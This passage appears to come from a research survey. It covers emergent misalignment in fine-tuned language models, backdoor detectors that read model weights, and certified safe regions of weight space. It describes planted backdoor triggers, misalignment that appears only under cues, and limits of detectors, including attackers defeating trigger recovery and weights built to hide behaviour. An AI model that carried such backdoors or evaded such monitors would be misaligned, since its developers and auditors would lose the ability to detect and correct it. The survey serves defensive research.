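More direct evidence comes from Arturi and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training on different harmful datasets changes overlapping subspaces of the weights in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Zhou and Rodolà mixed a medical adapter with a financial one, and the mixtures also stayed misaligned along the line between the two adapters. Both results suggest that training on different advice datasets leads to neighbouring or connected places in weight space.

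Nadaf tested whether the lessons from the four domains reinforce each other by training one adapter on all four, with the total amount of data held fixed. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, compared with 115.6 after adding four separately trained adapters. Training on a harmless four-domain mixture raised it by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the rise is specific to bad data. When Nadaf included the probability of aligned answers in the score, the added adapters scored higher than the jointly trained one.

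### Searching for other solutions

A model that learns to give risky financial advice need not become broadly misaligned. There could be weight settings that fit the training data equally well without changing its other behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such settings by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might push the weights out of one minimum of the loss and into another.

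They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better broad alignment than the other. The largest such gap in alignment shrank as they tested the models on more questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Either all the runs reached the same minimum, or they reached different minima that all produce misalignment. The search covered one dataset and one model, and changing the schedule does not change the training objective or the starting point. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that the narrow solution is harder to reach and less stable than the general one.

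Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early gave a better combination of task skill and alignment. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and measured misalignment relative to copies trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one of two. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code skill after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no significant misalignment. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last safe checkpoint.

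So training can pass through models that have learned the narrow skill without becoming broadly misaligned. This is compatible with the schedule search, because those safe checkpoints generally have a somewhat higher loss, and Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment rises as the loss falls. But a checkpoint counts as safe here if the test shows no significant difference, and a larger test might detect misalignment at an earlier checkpoint.

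Nadaf's measurements suggest that the shift towards misaligned answers begins at the first step of fine-tuning. A first step on insecure code made misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones. A step on the same code with an educational purpose had a slightly smaller effect, and the difference was about 7% of the effect they shared. A step on harmless chat had a larger effect than either, so a monitor that tracked only this shift would also flag ordinary fine-tuning.

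### The rank of the adapter

The outcome also depends on which points training can reach in weight space. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks. A higher rank allows a larger set of weight changes.

| LoRA rank | Broad misalignment | Insecure code |
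|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Each row is a single run. In four further runs, rank 32 averaged 3.4% and full fine-tuning 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already has. With more capacity, they suggest, the model can learn the skill without strengthening the persona.

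Cundy (2025) had proposed the same idea a year earlier in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* and tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the same model. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. Very high ranks reduced misalignment in both experiments, but the results at low ranks differed. Cundy's misalignment rates were only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs, the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapters, so rank may not be the only cause.

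More capacity doesn't prevent misalignment with every dataset. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, where misalignment from insecure code was at most about 2% at every rank.

Drake and Eberstadt also looked at the weights directly. After LoRA training on insecure code, the share of the weight change that writes along their persona direction was 3.7 times the share expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either. Because the residual stream has about 5,000 dimensions, 3.7 times chance is still less than a tenth of one per cent of the change. The concentration also disappeared when they defined the persona direction using separate data, so it is a weak basis for describing a region.

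Pushing a model away from the persona direction can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the activations away from it during full fine-tuning on medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion one. Unlike Nadaf's projection, steering pushes the activations past zero to the opposite side, and training may then compensate.

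### Changing the starting model

A developer can also train a model to make later misalignment harder to induce. One method attaches a misaligned adapter to the model, freezes the adapter, and trains the model's own weights until the model behaves normally outside the adapter's subject. The developer then removes the adapter and repeats this with a new one. In a small trial on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, five rounds using medical adapters roughly halved the broad misalignment that new adapters caused. This also held for financial and sports adapters, although they became just as harmful in their own subjects as before.

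The transfer between subjects supports the idea that these lessons cause broad harm in the same way. It also means that a weight change can be dangerous in one model and much less dangerous in another. A list of misaligned directions measured in one starting model may not apply after further training.

### Dependence on the data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give the strongest evidence against a single shared place. They computed the direction in each misaligned model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, then measured the cosine similarity between different models' directions.

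| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct models trained on | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |

The advice models are similar to each other, but the code model is nearly unrelated to them. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the code model's direction from it made it more misaligned.

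This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that code shares the persona structure. But Nadaf found the code subspace by changing the description of the author in a model that had not yet been trained on anything harmful. Nadaf also compared activation changes in three trained models, all of which were trained on advice. Those changes had very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random adapters, but this does not show that training on code would change activations in the same direction.

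Format explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the subject of a prompt from the task, such as giving advice or writing a summary. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same subject. A model's apparent position therefore depends on the test prompts, as it does for the safe set in general.

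In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how easily an accidental feature of the data can mislead researchers. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were matched, the model became misaligned again. Nadaf notes that this casts doubt on the apparent immunity, but not on the original misalignment.

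Rao and colleagues also checked the training path of the adapter's weights for sharp turns, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one turn around step 200, but it did not match the change in behaviour. Later phases had many turns whether the model was getting better or worse.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Even one of the original controls can produce misaligned answers when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure code presented as educational and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt said that the answer was material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both prompts. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. In Nadaf's smaller model, training on the educational code produced misalignment even without such a cue, at rates of 4.5%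 to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code.

Later training on good examples can also leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to format them as Python code. Early stopping has a related weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B early, and the model passed their ordinary test, but under adversarial prompts it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

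## Detectors that read the weights

A behavioural test can miss misalignment that depends on a cue if the test doesn't include that cue. But the weights must somehow encode the model's response to the cue, so a detector that reads the weights might find the misalignment even if nobody knows the cue.

Published detectors that read a model's weights can often show that the model has changed. Under narrow conditions, they can also identify kinds of change that their designers already had examples of. None of them can show that a model is safe. Most of the tests involve backdoors, because researchers can plant one and then know exactly which models a detector should flag.

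### Has the model changed?

Anyone who has the parent model's weights can detect a change by subtracting them from the derived model's weights. This is little help in judging safety, because every fine-tuning run changes the weights and the size of the change is a poor predictor of harm.

The question is harder to answer without the parent model. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a network that takes another model's weights as input and accounts for their symmetries. On small language models, it can detect fine-tuning. It can also identify which weights changed, with half the error of earlier networks of this kind.

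General-purpose language models can do some of this too. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models as plain text. Each model had 190 million weights, and one had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could not run code. It identified the backdoored model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they appeared only in a short extra training run, it succeeded in 7 of 10, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in six.

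Astra never found the trigger, and its explanations were wrong. In the first case, it relied on a few rare tokens that only the poisoned model had learned to use, and it misidentified this side effect of the attack as the trigger. The model probably learned to use these tokens because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary.

### Watching the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight change to decide what to look for while the model runs. Their method has four steps:

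1. Subtract the parent's weights from the fine-tuned model's, ΔW = W_tuned − W_parent. They do this for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream.
2. Split each ΔW into simple parts, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest first. Each part responds to inputs along a direction v and writes along a direction u, with strength σ. The singular vectors u₁ to u₂₀ from each matrix give 40 directions per layer.
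3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations of any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

Suppose the main direction of change is u₁ = (1, 0), and ordinary text gives cosines between −0.1 and 0.2. A token with activations (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8, so the program flags it.

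The false-alarm rate falls as the program sees more ordinary text. After n − 1 conversations, the next one sets a new low or high along a given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower:

| Models tested | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
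|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, five kinds | 100% for four kinds, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Models trained to forget a topic | 36.2–95.4% | 0.74–1.79% |

Common trigger words explain little of the shortfall in the LoRA result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to trigger words, such as "2024", that also appear in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with unusual words, the share of flagged conversations rose only to 69.7%.

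On the five models with poisoned feedback, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's behaviour, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

These alarms flag conversations rather than models, so a backdoor raises no alarm until someone uses the trigger. If the trigger appears in the conversations used for calibration, the recorded range expands to include it. The method also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, since it flags a planted backdoor and a topic the model was deliberately made to forget in the same way.

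To see what released models had learned, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen also had six directions related to politics, while the others had none. All three had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

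OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of these findings against it. About 0.1% of the data concerned Midjourney, and three directions reflected it. But political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data and produced no direction. They suggest that some training data doesn't change behaviour much. An auditor can't conclude from a missing direction that the training data didn't cover a topic.

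### Classifiers trained on known adapters

A site that hosts thousands of adapters can't easily run and test each one. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a classifier that never runs the model. It takes the changes that an adapter makes to the four attention matrices of one layer (query, key, value and output) and computes five statistics for each:

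- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the length of the whole change
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is higher when they are more equal
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is higher when a few of them are extreme.

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give a share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. The team expected backdoors to look more like the first case, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response can dominate the weight change.

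The result is a signature of 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 or 3 billion weights), the team trained a separate classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. They made the poisoned adapters by inserting a trigger into 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. Half the poisoned adapters used the rare token "cf" and the other half used the phrase "Important update:". The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones per family.

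The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from datasets the classifier had already seen. The 100% accuracy therefore applies to new examples of familiar kinds. It doesn't show that the classifier would recognise another kind of backdoor, or emergent misalignment. Even for familiar kinds, zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

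Other work suggests that such classifiers don't transfer well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tried to detect poisoned adapters by measuring how much the size of an adapter's change varies between matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the AUC (the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one) was 1.00. On the 7-billion version it was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, because the random seed affected the statistic more than the poison did. Even on the small model, the threshold chosen for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle's behavioural detector, which uses a set of test prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

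A research programme of the US intelligence agencies came to a similar conclusion. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that weight analysis works best on small models when the defender has reference models, and gets much worse on large, complex models. One of the programme's linear classifiers had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 on five collections of models but only 0.52 on a sixth, where another method reached 0.93.

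Their results also show how weight symmetries affect detection. For one group of image classifiers trained from separate random starts, sorting the numbers in each weight matrix before classification raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, because the order of the units no longer mattered. Sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for another group, whose models generally started from pre-trained weights. Units already correspond across such models, so sorting removes useful information about their order.

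*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides a better test of detection on unfamiliar kinds of attack. It trains a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, using only harmless oddities as examples. On standard backdoors, which were absent from its training, the model had an AUC of 0.93 and caught 94% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In a second test with four kinds of backdoor, its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. A hand-made statistic did better on the standard kind, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC fell to 0.45 on a fainter kind. Training on varied oddities seems to help with new attacks, although these transformers had only about 2,000 weights each.

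### Inferring the objective or the trigger

A more informative detector would let an auditor identify what a weight change was trained to do. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Eight came from DPO training that rewarded the more harmful of two answers, six from DPO training that rewarded the less helpful one, and ten healthy adapters from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. A classifier that used the directions, shapes and sizes of the weight changes separated every pair of groups perfectly.

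The test groups had only two to five adapters each. The healthy adapters were also trained with a different method from the others, so the classifier may have detected DPO rather than harm. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful training is more convincing because both used DPO with the same settings.

The link to behaviour is weaker. The harmful adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, the unhelpful ones with 15.3% and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score for unwanted change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But the score was close to its maximum for both DPO groups, so a high score didn't necessarily mean an adapter was dangerous. Within the harmful group, the length of the weight change ranked the adapters by compliance almost perfectly. This length may therefore be a good measure of severity once an auditor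 knows what kind of change occurred.

Paul also made ten adapters without training, by writing a steering direction directly into the weights. The classifier scored all of them lower than any DPO adapter. These adapters produced incoherent text, so they aren't a realistic attack, but the result shows that a classifier can fail badly on a kind of change missing from its training data.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to recover the trigger itself. The test models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

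The program takes the difference ΔW between the suspect and a clean fine-tuned model. For each token k in the vocabulary, it multiplies ΔW by the token's usual activations x(k) at that layer, measured in the trusted parent. The length of the result, s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖, shows how strongly the change affects that token. These raw scores are of little use by themselves, because two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The program therefore compares each score with the scores of the same token in clean models:

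z(k) = (s(k) − mean of clean scores) / standard deviation of clean scores.

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model, while clean models average 8.5 for that token with a standard deviation of 1. Another token scores 5, while clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but the second is the better candidate because its z-score is 5, compared with 0.5 for the first.

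The program's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The program needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same parent model, but it needs no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the program had read were restored to their original values. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

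General-purpose models are further from this goal. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of adapters, one mundane and one that made a model lie or run a scam, and it picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. When the mundane adapter was paired with a backdoored one instead, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified what the malicious or backdoored adapters did.

### How many alarms are real

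A detector with impressive error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if bad models are rare. If a share p of adapters is bad, and the detector flags a share d of the bad ones and f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a site hosts 10,000 adapters, and 10 are bad. The second row of the table uses the rates Kabra and colleagues measured on tiny transformers.

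| Detector | Bad adapters flagged | Good adapters flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 94% detection, 20% false alarms | 9.4 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50% |

Even with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters without an alarm, 60 times as many as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested for each model family.

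The first detector would still be useful for screening, because it cuts the number of adapters to examine from 10,000 to about 110. But the next test has to be able to confirm that an adapter has a backdoor, and ordinary prompts may not activate it. A method like Khilar's could help by suggesting words to try.

### What a clean result means

If a detector raises no alarm, the model lacks the patterns that the detector measures, but it may still be unsafe in other ways. Methods that subtract the parent model's weights miss any fault the parent had, because it cancels out. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others.

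Some faults arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted backdoor. A classifier for accidental misalignment would also need behavioural tests to label its training examples, so it would miss the kinds of misalignment that those tests miss.

Detectors that read the weights also have a theoretical limit. Cryptographic results reviewed by Khilar show that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. Showing that a model is safe therefore needs a different approach, such as a formal proof that it meets a stated requirement.

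### Monitoring a training run

A developer could apply these detectors to each saved checkpoint of a training run, which might give early warning. The best evidence for this comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who saved checkpoints every 100 steps while training backdoors into models. The backdoors began to work reliably around step 250, but at step 100 their method already flagged every triggered conversation for two of the three kinds of backdoor. For the third kind, it flagged 85% of them in one run and 71% in another.

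However, the researchers supplied the triggered conversations. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to interpret the changed directions at each checkpoint, as Zhong and Raghunathan did for released models, using a million conversations. The checkpoints would also have to be at most a few dozen steps apart, because safety can change within that many steps.

The developer would also need clean runs for comparison, with the same starting model and similar settings. Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size. Learning rates usually vary within a run, so a fixed threshold could cause false alarms at some stages and miss problems at others.

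Averages over the whole model may not be enough to detect harmful training. In a pilot study, Paul found that after 600 steps of harmful training, the size and spread of an adapter's weight changes were within 4% of the healthy average, although its behaviour had changed more than at any earlier checkpoint. A classifier that used separate statistics for each layer still detected the problem.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real chance would probably be lower, but a developer would still need a rule for when an alarm justifies stopping the run.

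Academic, independent and government-funded researchers developed these detectors, and their studies don't establish whether frontier developers use weight-based checks on their own training runs.

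## Proving that a whole set of weights is safe

Peng and colleagues found the safety basin by testing a few models along random lines, so there could be unsafe models between the ones they tested. A formal proof can cover every weight setting in a region, including ones nobody has trained or tested. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have produced such proofs for small image networks and for single layers on top of large language models, but not for a model that generates text.

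### A box of safe models

They call the region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected piece of the safe set that contains the current model, so every model in it has an average score of at most the limit δ. They look for the largest such region they can find, to leave as much room for updates as possible. Searching over connected sets of any shape is intractable, so in practice they use boxes, which have a lower and an upper bound for each weight. A box has a short description, and checking whether a model is inside it takes only one comparison per bound.

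In the network with one hidden unit, suppose the product ab of the two weights must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. The safe networks near (1, 1) form a long curved strip. The largest box around (1, 1) lets each weight range from about 0.949 to 1.048, so it covers only a small part of the strip and excludes (2, 0.5), which computes the same function as (1, 1). Around (100, 0.01), the largest box allows a to range from 94.9 to 104.8 and b from 0.00949 to 0.01048. This box has the same area as the first because, unlike a single distance applied in all directions, a box can allow a different range for each weight.

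### Bounding every network at once

A box contains infinitely many networks, so a program can't test them one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one run by using intervals in place of numbers. If two weights both lie in [0.9, 1.1], their product lies in [0.81, 1.21]. To add two intervals, the program adds their lower ends and their upper ends. If a unit's output never falls as its input rises, as with ReLU, the program applies the unit's function to both ends of the interval. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound for every output. This takes at most four times as much computation as a normal run.

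For a classifier, the program counts a test case as correct only if the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bound for every other class. Suppose a hateful message scores at least 0.3 for "hate speech" and at most 0.1 for "not hate speech". Then every network in the box labels the message correctly. If the second bound were 0.4, the program would count an error, even if no network in the box makes one.

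Interval arithmetic always gives valid bounds, but they can be much too wide. For example, q − q is always 0, but if q lies in [0.9, 1.1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] because it treats the two occurrences of q as independent. The same problem can arise throughout a network, since each unit feeds many units in the next layer.

This slack can multiply with depth. Suppose x and y each lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. One layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next recovers x as half their sum and y as half their difference. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] for both x + y and x − y, so it gives the same interval for the recovered x and y. Their intervals have doubled in width, although x and y have not changed. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

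In a deep network, even a small interval on an early weight can make the final bounds useless. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect their boxes to be narrow in the early layers and wider in the later ones. If the network is deep enough, the early layers may be effectively frozen.

The bound on the average over test cases is also loose, because the program bounds each case separately. Suppose one case fails only when a weight is above 0.5 and another only when it is below −0.5. If the box lets this weight range from −1 to 1, each case fails somewhere in the box, so the program counts two errors even though no single network in the box makes both.

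### Finding the box and staying inside it

The team searches for a large box with a primal-dual algorithm, which combines the size of the box and the safety limit in one formula:

L = size of the box + λ · (δ − bound on the average score).

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. The program alternates between adjusting the sides of the box to increase L and adjusting λ. It raises λ while the box breaks the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the box is within the limit. Accuracy guides this search poorly because it changes in jumps, so the program uses the probability of the right answer instead. After the search, it calculates the certificate from the true accuracy.

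Maximizing the box's size doesn't always leave the most room for learning the next task. In one run, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room appeared early. The search seems to gain volume by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the important weights almost fixed. The team therefore saves several boxes during the search and later uses the closest one, or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

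The program keeps training inside the box by checking the weights after every step and moving any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit. For example, if a weight has limits of 0.9 and 1.1 and training moves it to 1.3, the program sets it back to 1.1. If the model must also remain good at a second task, the team computes a box for that task and keeps the weights in the overlap of the two.

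The guarantee can make it harder for a network to learn new tasks. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a network confined to a plain box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to about 39% when the team fixed the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task and searched for a box in the others. When the team used a little data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73% with 82.5% of the weights fixed. These figures are averages over 15 runs that varied widely. They suggest that a certified box is much more useful if the developer knows roughly what the next update will be for.

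### The sampling error

Interval bounds cover every network in the box, but only on the test cases the program has used. To extend the guarantee to the whole distribution of inputs, the team applies the same sampling correction as for a test of a single model, which is called the Hoeffding margin. With 1,000 cases and 99% confidence, the margin is

√(ln 100 / 2,000) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. If the program's bound on errors is 3% for these cases, the certificate can promise only 7.8%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so a margin of 0.01 points takes about 230 million. If no case fails anywhere in the box, a sharper calculation needs only about 46,000 to certify an error rate of 0.01%.

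One sample is enough for the whole box, however many networks it contains. The program scores each case using the worst bound over the box, so the score depends only on the box and the case. The certificate therefore holds even for a network that an attacker picks from the box after seeing the test.

This argument works only if the developer fixes the box before drawing the final test cases. Suppose users ask about 1,000 topics equally often, and the model's behaviour on each topic depends on a separate weight. A random test of 1,000 questions will miss about 37% of the topics. If the search uses these same questions, it can widen the box without limit along the weights for the missed topics. Every network in the box then passes all 1,000 questions, and the formula gives an upper bound of 4.8% on the error rate. But some of these networks fail on about 37% of the questions users ask. A fresh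 sample would reveal the problem because it would include many of the missed topics.

Saving several boxes requires a further correction. The digit experiments used 200 search steps and saved a box every 20 steps, for a total of ten. If each box has a 1% chance of a false certificate, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. Limiting each box to a 0.1% chance keeps the total chance within 1%, but raises the margin for 1,000 cases from 4.8 to 5.9 points.

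Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation data should be separate from the training data, but in their published pseudocode the box search receives the same data that trained the model. The Hoeffding formula applies to the final certificate only if that certificate uses a fresh sample.

The test cases must also be independent draws from the stated distribution, so a developer can't improve the certificate by adding hand-picked difficult prompts. A box certified only on plain questions could still contain a model like the GPT-4o version trained on poisoned fish recipes.

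### What the experiments certified

The property in all the experiments was accuracy on an earlier task.

| Task | Part of the network in the box |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The whole network: two small convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | The final classifier on top of ResNet18, an image network |
| Hate speech | One linear layer on frozen language-model embeddings |
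| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer on frozen language-model embeddings |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. For hate speech, the team used embeddings from five models, including one from OpenAI. They trained a linear layer on one dataset, computed a box for it, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first dataset, and the actual accuracy was higher.

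Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes as good as with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a baseline method that penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. But the baseline for hate speech used embeddings from only one of the five models, M2-BERT, so better embeddings could be the reason where another model beat it.

On the image tasks, the method was generally competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 setting, its actual accuracy was higher than theirs, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower. The method required modest extra computing. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

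The team argues that the method can handle arbitrarily large language models. It can, in the sense that a linear layer can be added on top of a model of any size, but the certificate applies only if the layers underneath stay fixed. The fine-tuning that removes refusals from chat models usually changes those layers.

Certifying those layers would be much harder. They are deep, so the intervals would become very wide. Some use response functions that do not always rise with the input, and these functions need extra treatment. A chat model's output also becomes part of its input as it generates an answer. If two networks in the box produce different first words, they have different inputs for the second word, so the bounds would have to cover every answer that any network in the box could produce.

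### Certified updates for control policies

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the same method to networks that choose actions. In one environment, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers trained a network on one map, then retrained it on a second map with the holes in different places. They wanted to guarantee that the retrained network would still avoid the holes on the first map.

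They begin by listing every position on the first map where some move could lead into a hole. In each of these positions, the network gives a probability to every move and takes the most probable one. Suppose at most M moves are safe in any position. The team requires the safe moves to have a total probability above

M / (M + 1).

With three safe moves and one unsafe one, this threshold is 0.75. If the safe moves' probabilities total more than 0.75, at least one of them is above 0.25 and the unsafe move's is below 0.25, so the most probable move must be safe. The program searches for the largest box in which the interval bounds guarantee this for every listed position.

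The list is complete, so it has no sampling error. The table shows average results over ten runs after retraining. The two grids use different styles of map.

| Retraining method | Grid | Dangerous positions handled safely, old map | Safe journeys, old map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 × 4 | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 4 × 4 | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 4 × 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
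| No restriction | 8 × 8 | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 8 × 8 | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 8 × 8 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the larger grid, the guarantee made the network somewhat less successful on the new map. The network for Frozen Lake had two hidden layers of 64 units. In a second environment, where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, the layers had 256 units. There, SafeAdapt again handled every dangerous position safely, while the other two methods handled 93% of them safely. It also did as well on the new task as unrestricted retraining.

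The guarantee covers only the old map, so the network could still fall into holes on the new one. The guarantee also assumes that the network always takes its most probable move, whereas chat models often choose words at random according to their probabilities. Chat models also have too many possible prompts to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, compared with 64 positions on an 8 × 8 grid.

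### Three certificates for a training run

Suppose a company reports that it fine-tuned a model on 1,000 medical conversations. An auditor might first want proof that this data and the stated training code produced the weights. A second proof would describe all the weights the run could have produced if, for example, an attacker had altered up to ten of the conversations. A third would show that all of those weights are safe. Researchers usually study these proofs separately, and having one doesn't provide the others.

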